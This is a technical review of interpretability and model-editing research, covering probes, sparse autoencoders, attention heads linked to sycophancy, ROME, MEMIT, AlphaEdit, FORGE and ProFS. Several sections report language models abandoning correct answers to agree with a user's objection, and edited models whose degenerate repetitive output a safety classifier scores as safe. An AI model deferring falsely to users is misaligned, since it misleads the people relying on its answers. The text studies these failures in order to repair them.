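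### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a model component. Given an activation vector $h$, it computes $\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$, an estimate of the probability that, for example, the model is being sycophantic. Training determines $w$ and $b$, and accuracy on new examples shows how easily the information can be read from that component. Researchers can also use $w$ as a direction for steering or editing.

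A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It approximates an activation vector as a sum of learned directions,

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,$$

where only a few of the strengths $f_i$ are above zero for any one input. People can often tell what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it. To find features behind a failure, researchers look for those that are more active when it occurs, then remove them and check whether the output changes.

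Without that last step, both tools show only that a component carries information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains why an accurate probe doesn't identify a cause. The probe may respond to something that accompanies the behaviour, such as the words "I think". Later layers may never use the information. And a powerful enough probe can fit noise. One remedy is to remove the direction the probe found and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits this method to Elazar and colleagues.

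In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) measured how much the features that carry information about truthfulness differ from those that cause a model's answers. They took a published truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B and ranked sparse autoencoder features by how well they matched the probe's direction, then by how much they influenced the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

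### The January 2026 study of attention heads

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for sycophancy and then intervened where they found it. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions, and responded to each answer with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They defined the sycophancy rate as the share of correct first answers that the model then changed to wrong ones.

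The researchers trained separate probes on the residual stream and the MLP output at every layer, and on every attention head. In Gemma, the best residual-stream probe was 99.6% accurate and the best MLP probe 97.3%. Probes on attention heads were highly accurate for only a small subset of heads, mostly in the middle layers. The researchers then studied the 32 best heads more closely and found that they attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's apology.

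Then they steered the models along each probe's direction, with the sign chosen to reduce sycophancy.

| Intervention | Sycophancy rate, Gemma-3-4B | Sycophancy rate, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP layers, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
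| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, but the evidence is much stronger for Llama. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of the benchmark. With a test set of that size, Gemma would have reversed 35 of 86 correct first answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama would have reversed 44 of 85 without steering and 21 of 84 with it, though steering Llama in a random direction achieved about a third of that reduction. On two other sets of questions, steering the heads lowered the reversal rate by between 1 and 8 percentage points.

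The MLP and residual-stream results show that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee effective steering. The residual-stream probe in Gemma was almost perfect, but steering along its direction did nothing useful. The residual stream must still play a causal role, since the model computes its answer from it. The direction that best separates the two groups of examples is probably not the one that later layers respond to.

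### Separating the opinion from the answer

Some heads help to produce every answer, so a head can affect a sycophantic answer without being specific to sycophancy. To distinguish the two kinds of head, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, patched activations from a plain multiple-choice question into two altered versions. One added the user's false opinion. The other contained no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, so that the right answer moved from D to B, for example. A head that retrieves answers should matter in both versions, while a head that carries the user's opinion should matter only in the first.

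In Llama-3.1-8B, the important heads from layer 17 onwards mattered whether or not the user had stated an opinion. Several earlier heads mattered only when the user had stated one. Ablating a few of these earlier heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. If the researchers had tested only prompts with an opinion, the later heads would have seemed just as responsible for the sycophancy, and editing them might have damaged the model's ability to answer at all.

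### Backups and counterweights

Even a well-designed intervention can mislead on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers evidence for a circuit strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. Ablation often fails to destroy the behaviour because other components compensate.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing the three name-copying heads from GPT-2 small lowers the model's score by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. Because a backup looks irrelevant while the main heads work, the researchers measure each head's effect with the main heads present and with them removed, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking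 placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. They then weakened the signal from these neurons by degrees. A component that switches on should stay flat until the signal falls below some level. Instead, the contribution of most later components followed a straight line,

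$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight: it already pushes against the main signal in the normal model, and its opposition shrinks as the signal fades. Of 81 components, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal.

Ahmad and colleagues found that the weights alone roughly predicted how strongly each compensating component would respond. If they are right, researchers could look for these components before changing anything. On either account, an ablation score can understate what a component does, and editing that component may remove less of the failure than expected.

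### Components with several jobs

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared the heads most involved in sycophancy with those most involved in telling true statements from false ones. In twelve open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same. Zeroing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy at judging facts, which went from 69% to 70%. These heads seem to help the model resist sycophancy, so a developer who switched them off to reduce it would make it far worse. Chen, Ying and colleagues suspect that the heads Pandey found track truth rather than the user's opinion, because his search contrasted correct opinions with incorrect ones.

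Pandey also found that many of the same heads were involved in agreement on matters of taste or politics, where there is no right answer, but that in these cases they wrote to the residual stream in a nearly perpendicular direction. Editing a direction within a head may therefore be more selective than removing the whole head.

Some attention heads contribute to almost everything a model does. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a few of these "universal heads", typically in the first two layers of Llama and Qwen models. Ablating them often made the model repeat itself endlessly. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) suggests that larger models pack more functions into each head, so this overlap may become a bigger problem as models grow.

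### Different prompts, different components

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced how GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs. They identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences built from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost nothing with those from the other. Nobody can test every phrasing, so Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can reliably predict how an intervention on a circuit will affect new phrasings. Some of the instability occurs even without rewording. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores in GPT-2 small varied from input to input even when computed exactly.

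*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that circuits that look different can carry out the same computation. This is more useful for understanding a model than for editing it, because an edit changes particular weights and may miss a second circuit that does the same job.

Results for sycophancy are mixed so far. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that 8 of the 10 most important early heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to 4 of 10, and some of the new heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer instead of promoting another. Genadi and colleagues studied "Are you sure?" challenges, so editing the heads they found might do little to reduce sycophancy when a user states an opinion.

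### Failures without a small set of components

Sometimes a behaviour may not depend on just a few components. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) tested 96 heads for their part in three kinds of sycophancy. It found 26 heads that mattered distinctly more for one kind than for the others, and no heads dedicated to either of the other two. The opinion signal that Chen, Ying and colleagues traced to a few heads in Llama-3.1-8B was spread over a broader set in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

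Mean ablation may fail to identify important heads more often in larger models. Pandey used it to show that Mistral-7B needed the shared heads, but the same test did not show this in two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, which he attributes to redundancy. In the newer Llama model, removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream still raised sycophancy by 27 points. A direction may therefore be a better target than a list of heads in large models, though two models from one family are weak evidence.

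Researchers can't tell which weights to change from a direction alone, because many components can write along it. A large patching effect isn't enough either. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that the patched component may only be passing on something that earlier weights computed.

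## Can methods built to change stored facts repair bad behaviour?

The best-known editing methods are designed to change facts, such as which city a landmark is in, by replacing one stored answer with another. A toxic or biased sentence has no single correct replacement, so these methods can repair it only if someone first decides what the model should have written instead. FORGE, a system published in October 2026, automates that decision. In tests on five small models, it reduced gender bias by at least 70% and did limited damage to the models' performance on ordinary text. The guarantees that come with its repairs cover far less than the tests did.

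### Changing one fact

Meng and colleagues developed ROME (rank-one model editing) in 2022, after causal tracing led them to the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. ROME is now mostly of historical interest, but newer editors still build on its formula. It treats the second matrix of one such layer, $W$, as a memory that maps a key $k$ to a value $Wk$. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the key is the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of "Space Needle", and the value is the vector the layer adds to the residual stream there. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, a researcher needs the key, a new value $v^*$, and a change to $W$ that makes it map the key to $v^*$.

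Meng and colleagues got the key by averaging over 50 short random texts that each ended in the subject's name, so that it would not depend on one context. To get the value, they ran gradient descent on the vector, with the weights fixed, until inserting it as the layer's output made the model predict "Paris". A penalty kept the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model would still describe the Space Needle as a tower.

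Many changes to $W$ would turn $k$ into $v^*$, and ROME uses the one that disturbs other inputs least. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that occur in ordinary text and the columns of $V$ the values that belong to them. The derivation assumes that training has already made $W$ the best least-squares fit, which means that $WKK^{\top}=VK^{\top}$. The new matrix $\hat W$ should minimise $\tfrac12\|\hat WK-V\|^2$ subject to $\hat Wk=v^*$. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint, and $C=KK^{\top}$, setting the derivative to zero gives

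$$\hat WC=VK^{\top}+\Lambda k^{\top}.$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ leaves $(\hat W-W)\,C=\Lambda k^{\top}$, so the change is $\Lambda(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$. The constraint then fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is

$$\Delta=\hat W-W=\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

The vector $v^*-Wk$ is the difference between the desired output and the current one. The matrix $C$ measures how heavily ordinary keys use each direction, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that $k$ produces exactly $v^*$. The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

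A two-dimensional case shows what the formula does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, $k=(1,0)$ and $v^*=(0,1)$. The gap is $(-1,1)$, and

$$\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited matrix turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$, as intended, and still leaves $(0,1)$ unchanged. But it also changes the output for $(1,1)$ from $(1,1)$ to $(0,2)$. This side effect occurs because $(1,1)$ partly overlaps with the key.

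$C$ can soften such side effects but seldom removes them. Suppose ordinary text contains the keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ equally often, so that $C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$. The same request now turns $(1,1)$ into $(0.5,1.5)$, half as far from the original as before, but it also turns $(0,1)$ into $(0.5,0.5)$. There are now two smaller side effects in place of one larger one. In general, the output for any input $x$ moves by

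$$\Delta x=(v^*-Wk)\;\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}x}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

An edit moves every output along the same line, by an amount that depends on how much the input overlaps with the key. For behaviour as well as facts, this overlap determines both how far the edit carries over to new wordings and how much it disturbs everything else.

ROME changed stored facts reliably, with little effect on related subjects. Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 deliberately false facts, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They edited 7,500 of these into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After editing, the false answer was more likely than the true one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with a paraphrase. On related subjects that should not have changed, the true answer was more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary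 fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on related subjects.

ROME changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Changing where the model places the Space Needle does not change which landmark it says Seattle is known for. Fifteen volunteers also found the edited model's text somewhat less fluent than a fine-tuned model's, a difference the automatic scores had not detected. Meng and colleagues presented the method as a tool for studying how models store facts, rather than a practical way to train them.

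### Many facts, and protected directions

MEMIT, a successor by many of the same researchers, changes thousands of facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, stacked the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and the gaps between wanted and current values in a matrix $R$, and computed

$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1},$$

where $C_0$ is a scaled version of $C$. The scale sets how much weight old associations get against new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main difference from ROME: ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT accepts the best compromise across the whole batch. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

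After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored 50.2%. Fine-tuning scored 99.4%, but the model could no longer write coherent text. MEMIT took 7.4 hours and fine-tuning about 29 minutes, although most of MEMIT's calculations could run in parallel. Like ROME, MEMIT handles only statements that link a subject to an object. It does not cover procedural knowledge, which is arguably closer to behaviour.

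*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the side effects of ROME and MEMIT on general abilities as substantial, and credits newer methods such as AlphaEdit with largely reducing them. In *AlphaEdit* (2024), Fang, Jiang and colleagues replaced the compromise between old and new associations with a prohibition. They collected keys for a sample of knowledge to preserve, typically 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, in a matrix $K_0$. They then looked for directions that these keys hardly use and built a projection matrix $P$ that keeps only those directions. Multiplying any change by $P$ before adding it to the weights gives

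$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0,$$

so the layer's output for the sampled keys stays the same however large the change is.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose ordinary text produces inputs only along the direction $(0,1)$. Then $P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$, and the second column of any projected change is zero, so the edit doesn't affect the output for $(0,1)$. The output for $(1,1)$ can still change, because that input lies partly outside the protected direction. If ordinary text used both directions, $P$ would be zero and no edit would be possible.

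Real keys use every direction at least slightly, so an exact projection would leave almost no room to edit. Fang and colleagues therefore treated a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^{\top}$, a measure of how heavily the sampled keys use it, was below 0.01. This makes the protection approximate even for the sample. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, AlphaEdit had installed 98.9% of the new facts, against 65.7% for MEMIT. It scored 67.9% on related facts, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% for the unedited model. The proof covers the sampled keys, but the keys of closely related subjects presumably lie partly outside the protected directions.

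AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model's design. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main editing scores on the original models and found that 99.8% of edits succeeded on Qwen2.5-3B. But the method had almost no effect on Phi-3, and only 45.3% of edits succeeded on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks the method's assumption that a change to the weights directly changes what is added to that stream.

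They ran into a more worrying problem with the text. The edited models scored well on facts but wrote incoherently. Part of the cause was a faulty text-generation function in the published code, yet replacing it fixed only the unedited models. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the rest came from another software fault or from the edits themselves. The scores for facts compare the probabilities of two answers, so they can look excellent for a model that can barely write a sentence. (The fact scores also fell in longer runs, by the time a model had received 5,000 edits.)

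### No replacement answer

All three methods need a new value, which can't be computed without the answer the model should give. For the Space Needle, that answer is "Paris". If a model continues a sentence about a woman with an insult, thousands of other continuations would be acceptable, so there is no single correct answer to use.

One way round this is to supply the replacement by hand. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) applies ROME, MEMIT and other methods to the ethical behaviour of AI agents. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) put moral judgements into a form that resembles a fact. Each of their 1,200 main test cases links an action to a judgement and gives an unusual alternative, chosen to make the test hard. In one, the model should complete a sentence about cheating on an exam with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty".

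ROME installed the new judgement in GPT-2 XL almost every time. The new judgement still came first in 79% of cases when Ripa and Davies reworded the verb, for example from "demonstrates" to "exemplifies", but in only 27% when they reworded the action. LoRA scored 93% and 86% on these two tests, while ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer scored below 20% on both. None of the methods affected other judgements much, though Ripa and Davies consider their test of this limited.

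ROME's formula makes its edits sensitive to wording. The key comes from the last token of the action phrase, so a different phrase for the same action gives a different key, which may overlap little with the original. This seldom matters for a fact about the Space Needle, since people nearly always call it by that name. It matters more for bad behaviour, because a user can state a false opinion in many ways, and an edit keyed to one of them may not change how the model responds to the others.

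Toxic language is harder still to correct, because the researcher has no fixed subject to edit and no replacement to insert. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats ROME and MEMIT as unsuitable for detoxification in their original form, because both target separate facts rather than a broad class of outputs.

### How FORGE builds a target

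*FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds the missing replacement from the model's second choices. It starts with a prompt that leads to a toxic continuation and works through the text one position at a time.

The model first writes a continuation by greedy decoding, always picking the most likely next token. A toxicity classifier scores the text from 0 to 1 after each token, and FORGE marks the token where the score first exceeds 0.1. That token may only complete a phrase that was already turning toxic, so FORGE deletes each of the last five tokens in turn and measures how far the score drops. It selects for repair the token whose removal lowers the score most.

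Next, FORGE tries each of the model's 30 most likely tokens in that position, and the classifier sorts them into toxic and acceptable candidates. The most likely acceptable candidate becomes the replacement, and the most likely toxic ones become the tokens to suppress.

As an invented example, suppose a model has written "She is so" and its top three candidates for the next word are "stupid", with a score of 5.0, "annoying", with 4.6, and "kind", with 4.2. If the classifier accepts only "kind", the edit has a definite target, which is to make "kind" outscore the other two in this context. This requires much less than naming the right answer, and the change should usually be small because "kind" already scored highly.

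This kind of localisation finds a place in the text, not the attention heads or neurons responsible. Hsu and colleagues chose in advance which weights to edit, and tried two ways of computing the change.

One way edits the output layer with a quadratic programme, a calculation that minimises a squared quantity subject to linear inequalities. It changes the token vectors $e_j$, which are the rows of the output matrix, in the score $e_j\cdot u$. It doesn't affect $u$, the final state of the residual stream, for a given context, because the model computes $u$ before it reaches the output layer. So the requirement

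$$(e_{\text{kind}}-e_{\text{stupid}})\cdot u\;\ge\;0.1$$

is linear in the weights, and the solver can meet it exactly. Similar inequalities protect other positions: those already repaired, and those in 50 neutral prompts about subjects such as weather and geography. At each protected position, the model's original first choice must stay at least 0.1 ahead of its competitors. Among all the changes that satisfy these conditions, the programme picks the smallest.

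Hsu and colleagues also restrict the change to four directions across the vocabulary, taken from the output matrix. For the smallest GPT-2, with vectors of length 768 and about 50,000 tokens, that leaves 3,072 numbers to find instead of nearly 39 million. The restricted edit can't raise the score of "kind" alone, because each direction changes the scores of many tokens together.

The other method adapts AlphaEdit. It changes middle-to-late MLP layers, using the activations at the faulty position as the key and moving the value towards the replacement token. A projection keeps the change away from directions that neutral text uses. FORGE also adds the keys of earlier repairs to the calculation, so later edits tend to avoid those keys.

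After either kind of edit, FORGE has the model write the whole continuation again and rechecks its toxicity score, because a sentence that avoids one insult may contain another a few words later. If the score has risen by more than 0.02, FORGE reverses the edit, adds the offending token to the list of tokens to suppress, and tries again. Otherwise it keeps the edit and moves on to the next toxic position, making up to 15 repairs per prompt.

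### Results on five models

Hsu and colleagues tested FORGE on models of up to 3 billion parameters, using at most 42 prompts for the repair and 1,886 different prompts for the evaluation. All came from the section on gender and sex in HolisticBias, a dataset of prompts that mention demographic groups. Their bias score adds up how far the average toxicity for each group lies from the average over all groups,

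$$\mathcal B=\sum_g\big|\bar T-T_g\big|.$$

In the table, each cell gives the change in bias, then the change in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | FORGE, projection | FORGE, quadratic programme | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −94.1%, +3.1% | −72.3%, +7.4% | −76.8%, +26.5% | −92.3%, +407% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −77.5%, +0.4% | −79.0%, +6.9% | −58.1%, +108% | −84.4%, +8,188% |
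| Qwen2.5-3B | −77.8%, +0.1% | −87.9%, +6.3% | −56.8%, +20.6% | −87.8%, +3,110% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −99.5%, +20.0% | −80.0%, +20.4% | +7.3%, +69.4% | −94.3%, +7,438% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −98.7%, +10.5% | −70.4%, +11.9% | −20.7%, +188% | −96.9%, +29,620% |

FORGE cut bias by 70.4% to 99.5% and raised perplexity by 20.4% at worst. Average toxicity fell by 70.5% to 93.7%. Full fine-tuning also reduced bias, but it destroyed the models. Perplexity in Llama-3.2-3B rose from about 14 to over 4,000, a level at which a model can hardly write coherent text, biased or not.

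A few edits produced a large improvement on new prompts. In GPT-2, only 9 of the 42 prompts needed a change to the output layer, and FORGE kept 16 edits in total. (The appendix lists 36 to 40 prompts per model as taking part in repair, presumably counting those that passed a looser filter.) The 16 edits reduced bias across the 1,886 evaluation prompts by 72.3%.

ROME, by contrast, mostly failed when Ripa and Davies reworded the action. The similarity between FORGE's evaluation prompts and the repaired ones probably explains part of the difference. But FORGE's edits are also broader than its step-by-step procedure suggests. They changed the edited matrices by 2% to 10% of their overall size, and edits to the output layer shifted the scores of many words at once. Such broad edits can affect prompts they were never computed for, but they can also do more damage. Edits computed from a few dozen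 prompts at most raised perplexity by 20%, which is not negligible.

The bias score can fall without the model treating groups more equally. If toxicity halves for every group, the score halves too, even though one group still gets twice as much abuse as another. Most of the reduction in bias may therefore reflect the reduction in toxicity. But the two don't always move together, since LoRA lowered toxicity in Llama-3.2-1B by 32.4% while bias went up.

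A low toxicity score also doesn't mean that the text is good. When Dong and colleagues tested two other editing methods, some edited models answered harmful requests by repeating a word such as "Car", and a safety classifier counted this as a safe answer. They call this pseudo-detoxification. One of the methods nearly eliminated unsafe responses but caused severe repetition, and stronger edits tended to make the trade-off worse. FORGE's acceptance check measures only toxicity, so it would accept such an answer. The perplexity results are reassuring about ordinary text, but Hsu and colleagues don't report testing whether the repaired continuations make sense.

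### What FORGE was compared with

The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker than the table suggests, and it doesn't include RLHF or DPO. Both LoRA and full fine-tuning used unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of each token in the toxic continuations, along with a second loss term that trains the models to predict clean text. Unlike DPO, unlikelihood training doesn't show the model a better answer to the same prompt. Hsu and colleagues didn't run DPO, though they could have done so by pairing each toxic continuation with its repaired version. They set RLHF aside because it needs large preference datasets and its corrections can't be traced to particular failures.

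Full fine-tuning also collapsed partly because of its stopping rule. Training ran until bias stopped improving on held-out examples, with no limit on perplexity, whereas FORGE used constraints or a projection to protect ordinary text. Hsu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by stopping training once perplexity passed a set limit. With the strictest limit, 1.2 times the starting value, training stopped after one pass through the data. Bias fell by 82.6% and perplexity rose by 22.9%, compared with a 407% rise in the main results. FORGE's projection still did better on both measures. The quadratic programme removed less bias than the early-stopped fine-tuning but raised perplexity only about a third as much. The test covered only GPT-2, so it is unknown how much of the far larger collapse in the other models a better stopping rule would have prevented.

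The case for FORGE is strongest when a developer has only a handful of failures to work from. When Hsu and colleagues varied the number of repair prompts for GPT-2 from 1 to 42, the results of both FORGE methods stabilised after a modest number, while those of LoRA and full fine-tuning kept fluctuating as prompts were added. These experiments don't cover developers with thousands of preference pairs.

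### Why the better method varied

The projection worked better on GPT-2 and the two Llama models, while the quadratic programme worked better on the two Qwen models. Hsu and colleagues suspected that the models produce toxic language at different depths. They tested this by setting the output of individual MLP layers to zero and measuring how much the toxicity of the generated text fell.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the largest drop came from a layer 67% of the way through the model, which is the last layer that the projection edits (its range starts at 28%). In Qwen2.5-3B, the largest drop came from layers 91% to 97% of the way through, beyond those that the projection edits and next to the output layer that the quadratic programme changes.

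This fits their explanation, but they report the probe for only two models, which they chose because the two methods ranked differently on them. Zeroing is also a crude test, and Hsu and colleagues had to exclude a signal from the first layer as spurious. Depth may help a developer choose between methods, but the projection still cut bias by 77.8% in Qwen2.5-3B, where the probe suggests that it was editing the wrong layers.

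### What the certificates prove

FORGE comes with three mathematical guarantees, which Hsu and colleagues call certificates. The first, which applies to both methods, is that each edit FORGE keeps while repairing a prompt can raise the toxicity of the greedy continuation by at most 0.02. This follows from the rule for keeping edits. The guarantee rules out a sudden jump, but it doesn't prove that toxicity falls. Fifteen repairs could in principle each add 0.02, for a total of 0.3.

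The other two apply only to the quadratic programme. The first is that at every repaired position, the replacement token outscores each suppressed token by at least 0.1. The second is that at every protected position, the model's original top-ranked token stays at least 0.1 ahead. Both are exact because they restate the constraints the solver satisfied, and it found a solution every time. WARP, an earlier method of this type, edited classifiers at a layer further inside the model, so it had to approximate its constraints.

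These two certificates hold only for particular values of $u$, the state that the output layer reads. A new prompt, or the same prompt with one word changed, gives a different $u$, and the inequality may fail there. The average reduction in bias measured on the 1,886 evaluation prompts is good evidence that the repairs often carry over, but no certificate covers any of those prompts. Hsu and colleagues say the next step is to extend the guarantees to unseen inputs of the same kind.

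Sampling weakens the guarantee even at a repaired position. Chatbots often draw the next token at random according to its probability instead of always taking the most likely one. In the invented example, "stupid" led "kind" by 0.8 before the edit, so a model choosing between the two would have picked "kind" about 31% of the time. A lead of 0.1 for "kind" after the edit raises that to about 52%, so a model that samples would still pick "stupid" nearly half the time, although greedy decoding never would. The programme looks for the smallest change that meets its conditions, so leads close to the minimum are likely to be common.

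All of this also depends on the toxicity classifier, whose output determines where the trouble starts, which tokens are acceptable and whether to keep an edit. An insult that the classifier misses will not trigger a repair. The bias score relies on the same kind of judgement.

On three of the five models, the projection reduced bias more than the quadratic programme did, even though only the first certificate covers the projection.

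### From toxic words to false agreement

Hsu and colleagues tested only toxic language about gender groups, which suits their approach. Insults are out of place in most contexts, so an edit that makes them less likely everywhere does little harm. The approach fits sycophancy less well. When a chatbot wrongly echoes a user's "B", FORGE would find that token, pick the correct "C" as the replacement and raise its score in that context. But B is the right answer to many other questions. If an edit to the output layer spread to those questions, it would make the model favour one letter over another without reducing its tendency to defer to users.

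A lasting repair would have to change how the user's opinion influences the model's answer, whichever answer letter that opinion favours. Pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user states an opinion give much more information about this influence than the wrong token in a single answer does.

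## Can an edit computed from paired examples replace preference training?

An edit can be computed from the same preference pairs that DPO uses, by comparing the model's activations on the two halves of each pair. Two research groups have tested such edits against DPO on toxic language, and both found that the edit removed more toxicity and took far less time. But their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and neither group ran full RLHF. There is less evidence for other behaviours. The newest method dates from October 2026, and its developers compared it only with prompts, steering and another kind of edit.

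### How ProFS finds toxic directions

ProFS (projection filter for subspaces), which Uppaal and colleagues first posted in 2024, edits a model's weights to reduce toxic language. Unlike FORGE, it needs no replacement word, because it only removes directions from the weights. The difficulty is finding directions that carry toxicity and little else.

The pairs came from an earlier study of DPO and toxicity. The harmless texts are based on Wikipedia, and a text generator steered towards toxicity wrote their counterparts. In one pair, NY 92 begins "as a short film" in the harmless text and as a dumpster fire in the other. The contrast is less clear in some pairs, such as one where both texts are bland sentences about netball.

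ProFS runs the model on both texts and records a vector for each at every layer it will edit. Uppaal and colleagues assume that these vectors have the form

$$x_{\text{toxic}}=a\,\mu+\text{toxic part}+\text{context}+\text{noise},\qquad x_{\text{harmless}}=a'\mu+\text{context}+\text{noise},$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector of the harmless texts. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels the shared context. What remains is the toxic part, some noise and a multiple of $\mu$, and ProFS then removes the component along $\mu$, a step known as centring. This step matters because $\mu$ seems to represent basic grammar. The GPT-2 tokens whose output vectors match it best are items such as commas, "and" and "the".

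The centred differences become the rows $t_i$ of a matrix $T$, and a singular value decomposition finds the directions that these rows share. The first direction is the unit vector $v_1$ that maximizes $\sum_i(t_i\cdot v_1)^2$, the second maximizes the same sum among unit vectors perpendicular to $v_1$, and so on. In GPT-2, the tokens that match the first two directions are mostly swear words. The third and fourth match words such as "disclaimer" and "globalization", which relate more to the topic than to toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues removed the first $k=2$ directions for GPT-2 medium and the first 10 for larger models by multiplying each edited MLP matrix by $I-\sum_{j=1}^{k}v_jv_j^{\top}$.

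Suppose the edit removes one direction, $v=(0.6,0.8)$, from a two-dimensional output. If the original matrix produces $(5,0)$, the overlap with $v$ is $5\times0.6=3$, so the edit subtracts $3v=(1.8,2.4)$ and leaves $(3.2,-2.4)$. The new output has no overlap with $v$, since $3.2\times0.6-2.4\times0.8=0$. The edit doesn't change an output such as $(4,-3)$, which already has no overlap with $v$.

The second number in the first output has changed from 0 to −2.4, which also affects any later layer that uses that number for something unrelated to toxicity.

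### ProFS against DPO

The main comparison used GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. Uppaal and colleagues gave each version of the model 1,199 prompts known to elicit toxic text and scored the continuations with a classifier.

| Version of GPT-2 medium | Pairs used | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| DPO | 500 | 37.6% | 29.8 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 36.4% | 29.9 |
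| ProFS | 50 | 30.6% | 31.4 |
| ProFS | 500 | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| ProFS without centring | 500 | 9.9% | 94.9 |

With 50 pairs, ProFS removed more toxicity than DPO did with 2,000. Quadrupling the number of pairs hardly helped DPO, so a shortage of data doesn't seem to explain the gap, although Uppaal and colleagues describe the result as an advantage in sample efficiency. ProFS also raised perplexity by 9%, while DPO left it almost unchanged. The DPO runs used default settings from earlier work, including $\beta=0.1$, which limits how far the model moves. With a looser limit, DPO might have removed more toxicity for a perplexity increase similar to that of ProFS, so the table doesn't show which method offers the better tradeoff between toxicity and perplexity.

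The edit can easily go wrong. Without centring (last row), toxicity fell to 9.9%, but the model wrote nonsense, following "Bloody Sunday" with fragments of code. Editing layers 15 to 24 gave the results in the table, but editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.6%, far above the unedited model's level.

ProFS took 16 seconds on one GPU, and DPO took about three minutes with the same 500 pairs. Neither method takes much compute for a model this small.

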